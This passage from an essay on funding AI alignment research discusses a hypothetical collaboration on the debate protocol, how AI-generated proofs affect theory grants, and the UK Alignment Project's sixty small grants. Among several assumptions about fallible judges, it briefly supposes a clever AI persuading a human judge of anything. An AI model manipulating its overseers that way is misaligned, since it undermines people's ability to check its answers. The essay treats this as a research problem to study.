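- **Look inside the judge.** The lower bound applies only if human judgement is a black box. The team would assume something definite about people, for instance that they are more reliable on short questions, and prove how many judgements this saves.
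- **Survive mistakes.** The team would look for conditions under which k wrong verdicts cause about k mistakes in learning and not a multiple of k.
- **Learn to be honest.** A good strategy is useless if training never finds it. The team would prove that standard methods can find it in simple cases, and test this on small language models.
- **Measure real arguments.** The team would take 200 arguments from medicine, software and law and estimate ρ for each. With three levels, catching a lie takes about 64 debates if ρ is 4, and about 125,000 if it is 50.

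A good director would start with the measurements in the last aim, because they are cheap and could show within a year or two that the theory covers few arguments that anybody cares about.

For example, Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, who co-invented the interactive proofs that debate is based on, could direct such a team. The PIs might be Scott Aaronson at Texas, Andrea Lincoln at Boston University, Ruth Urner at York and Sivan Sabato at McMaster, both in Canada, and Marcelo Mattar, a cognitive scientist at New York University. Goldwasser, Lincoln and Mattar already advise the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for alignment research. With six investigators, an equal share of the direct costs would be about $278,000 a year. That would pay for two postdocs and a month of summer salary, and leave about $98,000 for students, meetings and experiments.

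| Date | Step | What the team would need |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2026 | Letter of intent | The main question and a core group of PIs |
| January 2027 | Foundation's reply | An invitation to continue |
| February 25, 2027 | Full proposal | Four aims and a four-year budget |
| September 2027 | Start | Postdocs ready to begin |
| 2029 | Team's own halfway check | Values of ρ for 200 arguments, and one model of a judge that gets round the lower bound |
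| 2031 | Year-four review | A theorem that covers both learning and wrong verdicts |
| 2034 | End | A protocol that developers have tried on work people cannot easily check |

The first three dates come from Carleton University, and the start assumes that the foundation keeps to its usual calendar.

A reviewer would find plenty to like, but might ask how anyone would know by 2034 that the problem was solved. The best test is probably whether the team has proved a theorem that guarantees honest answers when the judge makes realistic mistakes and the debaters have to learn. The weakness of this test is that the team itself would choose which mistakes count as realistic.

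The field's speed is a more practical difficulty. Between June 2025 and November 2026, researchers published the prover-estimator protocol, found and fixed an error in its main theorem, replaced it with a better one, proved a limit on all such protocols and began a theory of learning. The imaginary team would have to describe its aims in February 2027 and get written approval to change them later. Resolution's founders, including Irving, think superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years. If they are right, a review in 2031 may come too late to matter.

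### Who could be a principal investigator

Irving could not be a PI on a project about the method he helped invent, because the foundation pays only faculty and he has left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for Resolution. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who designed the prover-estimator protocol with him, work at Google DeepMind. All three could join, but only as unfunded members.

The other problems have the same difficulty or a worse one. Shallow Review estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on ARC's approach, and ARC is not a university. Daniel Murfet lost his eligibility when he gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

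In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, and announced at a press conference afterwards that he would leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. As a Canadian professor with a Fields Medal, he could have directed almost any Simons Collaboration he liked, but the grant would have required him to stay at a university. Tsimerman considers AI safety the most important question of our time, and thinks the best place for him to work on it is inside a company that builds AI.

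Other companies are recruiting too. Ken Ono took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become the founding mathematician of Axiom Math, a start-up that checks proofs with AI. Physics Today reports that investors have valued it at $1.6 billion and that Ono has shares as well as a salary. A Simons Collaboration can't match that offer with a month of summer pay.

Even under the faculty rule, a team would have plenty of people to choose from if it did not insist on alignment specialists. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found the error in the prover-estimator theorem, are at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin. Economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford have recently taken grants for alignment research. It from Qubit began with few people who knew both of its subjects and added more by training fellows in both. A collaboration on debate could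 do the same for complexity theory and alignment.

That would take several years, and the specialists would have to teach the newcomers without pay. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and its founders admit they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. Under the current rules, a Simons Collaboration could do little for those people except give them better-informed colleagues at universities.

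### When an AI writes the proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that each result took on average about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The month before, the same model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

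OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a wrong sign, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with material for the proof checker Lean, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who sees proofs going from scarce to abundant and people struggling to understand them as fast as they appear. Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at MIT, gave up on the Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages.

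The Simons Foundation (2026) responded on October 15 by announcing a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians cope with AI. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), it will support workshops, conferences and other work on assessing AI-assisted results and setting standards for reviewing them, and the companies will supply AI tools and computing. The sum is close to the $14 million that one full-length collaboration costs. Some mathematicians did not welcome the effort. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," the Association for Human Mathematics told Euronews (*OpenAI tries to solve mathematician backlash problem*, 2026).

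The flood of AI-written proofs seems to weaken the case for seven-year theory grants, especially those that depend on one theorem. The foundation takes about ten months from letter to first payment, and an AI may prove the letter's theorems in that time. Three hours of computing also costs far less than a postdoc. A team that had promised to solve the Navier–Stokes problem by 2033 would now need a new plan. Jon Keating's collaboration on the zeta function is an early test. OpenAI's manuscripts appeared about two months after the foundation announced the grant, and according to Constantin, one of them identifies a region where the function has no zeros. Keating's programme still has a purpose because it never depended on one theorem.

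The other conclusion is that people should spend their time choosing definitions and judging whether a theorem matters. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and think the best human researchers are still better than AI at deciding what is worth proving. The history of debate supports them. The error in the prover-estimator paper came from its definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities where it needed the overall probability that each part is wrong. A computer could have shown that the proof failed, but somebody still had to choose another definition and decide whether it described arguments people should trust.

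Lechner and colleagues did something similar when they asked how debaters learn. Earlier theorists scored each debater on winning the argument, which works if both debaters know the judge's rules. When they have to discover the rules, this score is much less useful, and cooperation sometimes works better. Checking the earlier proofs for mistakes would not have revealed this, because they were about debaters who already know the rules.

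For alignment theory, the second conclusion seems closer to the truth. A theorem about honest debate offers no protection if real judges differ from the judge in the theorem, and Lean cannot check whether they do. But a Simons Collaboration should not necessarily carry on as before. Much of the usual budget pays young researchers to prove things, and a team starting in 2027 might want fewer of these researchers, more computing, and more time with people who study how judges go wrong. Access to companies' private models could be a problem. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study has warned that companies' use of these models for mathematics may create a "two-tier system", as Constantin reported, and a university team would be in the lower tier.

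The advantage may also be temporary. Resolution's founders expect machines to eventually learn to choose good definitions too. If that happens by 2030, the last years of a grant ending in 2034 will be hard to justify on either view.

### Sixty small grants

AISI took nearly the opposite approach in the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also got computing and advice from AISI's researchers. Total funding reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

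£27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which would pay for two and a half full-length Simons Collaborations. Divided equally among 60 projects, it comes to £450,000 each, or about $600,000.

Small grants let a funder back people who disagree about what the problem is. One of the 60 went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues, who use the economics of incentives and information to study AI. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Ganguli of Stanford, who are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. A third went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A Simons Collaboration could not have paid LawZero. No director would put these three projects in one team, and a funder that had to choose between them would have to guess.

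Numbers help too. If each of 60 projects has a 3% chance of an important result, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 84%.

OpenAI gave a similar reason for contributing, saying that the field needs "uncorrelated" work in case today's main methods fail. However, if most of the projects assume that people can reliably judge short arguments, those projects could all fail for the same reason.

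A single large team can agree on a common model and stick to it. Suppose three groups with small grants study debate with fallible judges. One assumes the judge makes random mistakes, another assumes a steady bias, and the third assumes a clever AI can persuade the judge of anything. Each group may prove a good theorem, but nobody will be able to combine the results. A collaboration could have all three test their protocols on the same hypothetical judges, as members of the Many Electron Problem collaboration ran their methods on the same model. It could also spend two years on a definition before proving anything, which is hard to propose for a £300,000 grant.

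Small grants are better for the theory of agents inside their world until somebody finds a definition that others want to use. They also suit the no-coincidence conjecture, because a few people with different ideas can work on it separately. Singular learning theory is harder to place, since it needs both mathematicians and engineers with access to large networks. Only debate already has enough shared definitions for a large team to build on.

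The people who ran the Alignment Project seem to have found small grants too limiting. Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist, left to start Resolution with other members of the alignment team that had managed the 60 awards. Its founders argue that researchers who exchange ideas every six months will get very few chances to do so if superintelligence is only a few years away, and that researchers pursuing different approaches should work in the same building. They want to raise $100 million to $150 million initially, at least seven times the cost of a full-length Simons Collaboration.

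When AISI announced the awards, it said another round would open in the summer. The Alignment Project now says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. It gives no reason, though losing the people who ran the first round must have made another round harder to run. AISI expects to offer other academic grants, but a professor cannot rely on that to promise a postdoc three years of work on alignment.
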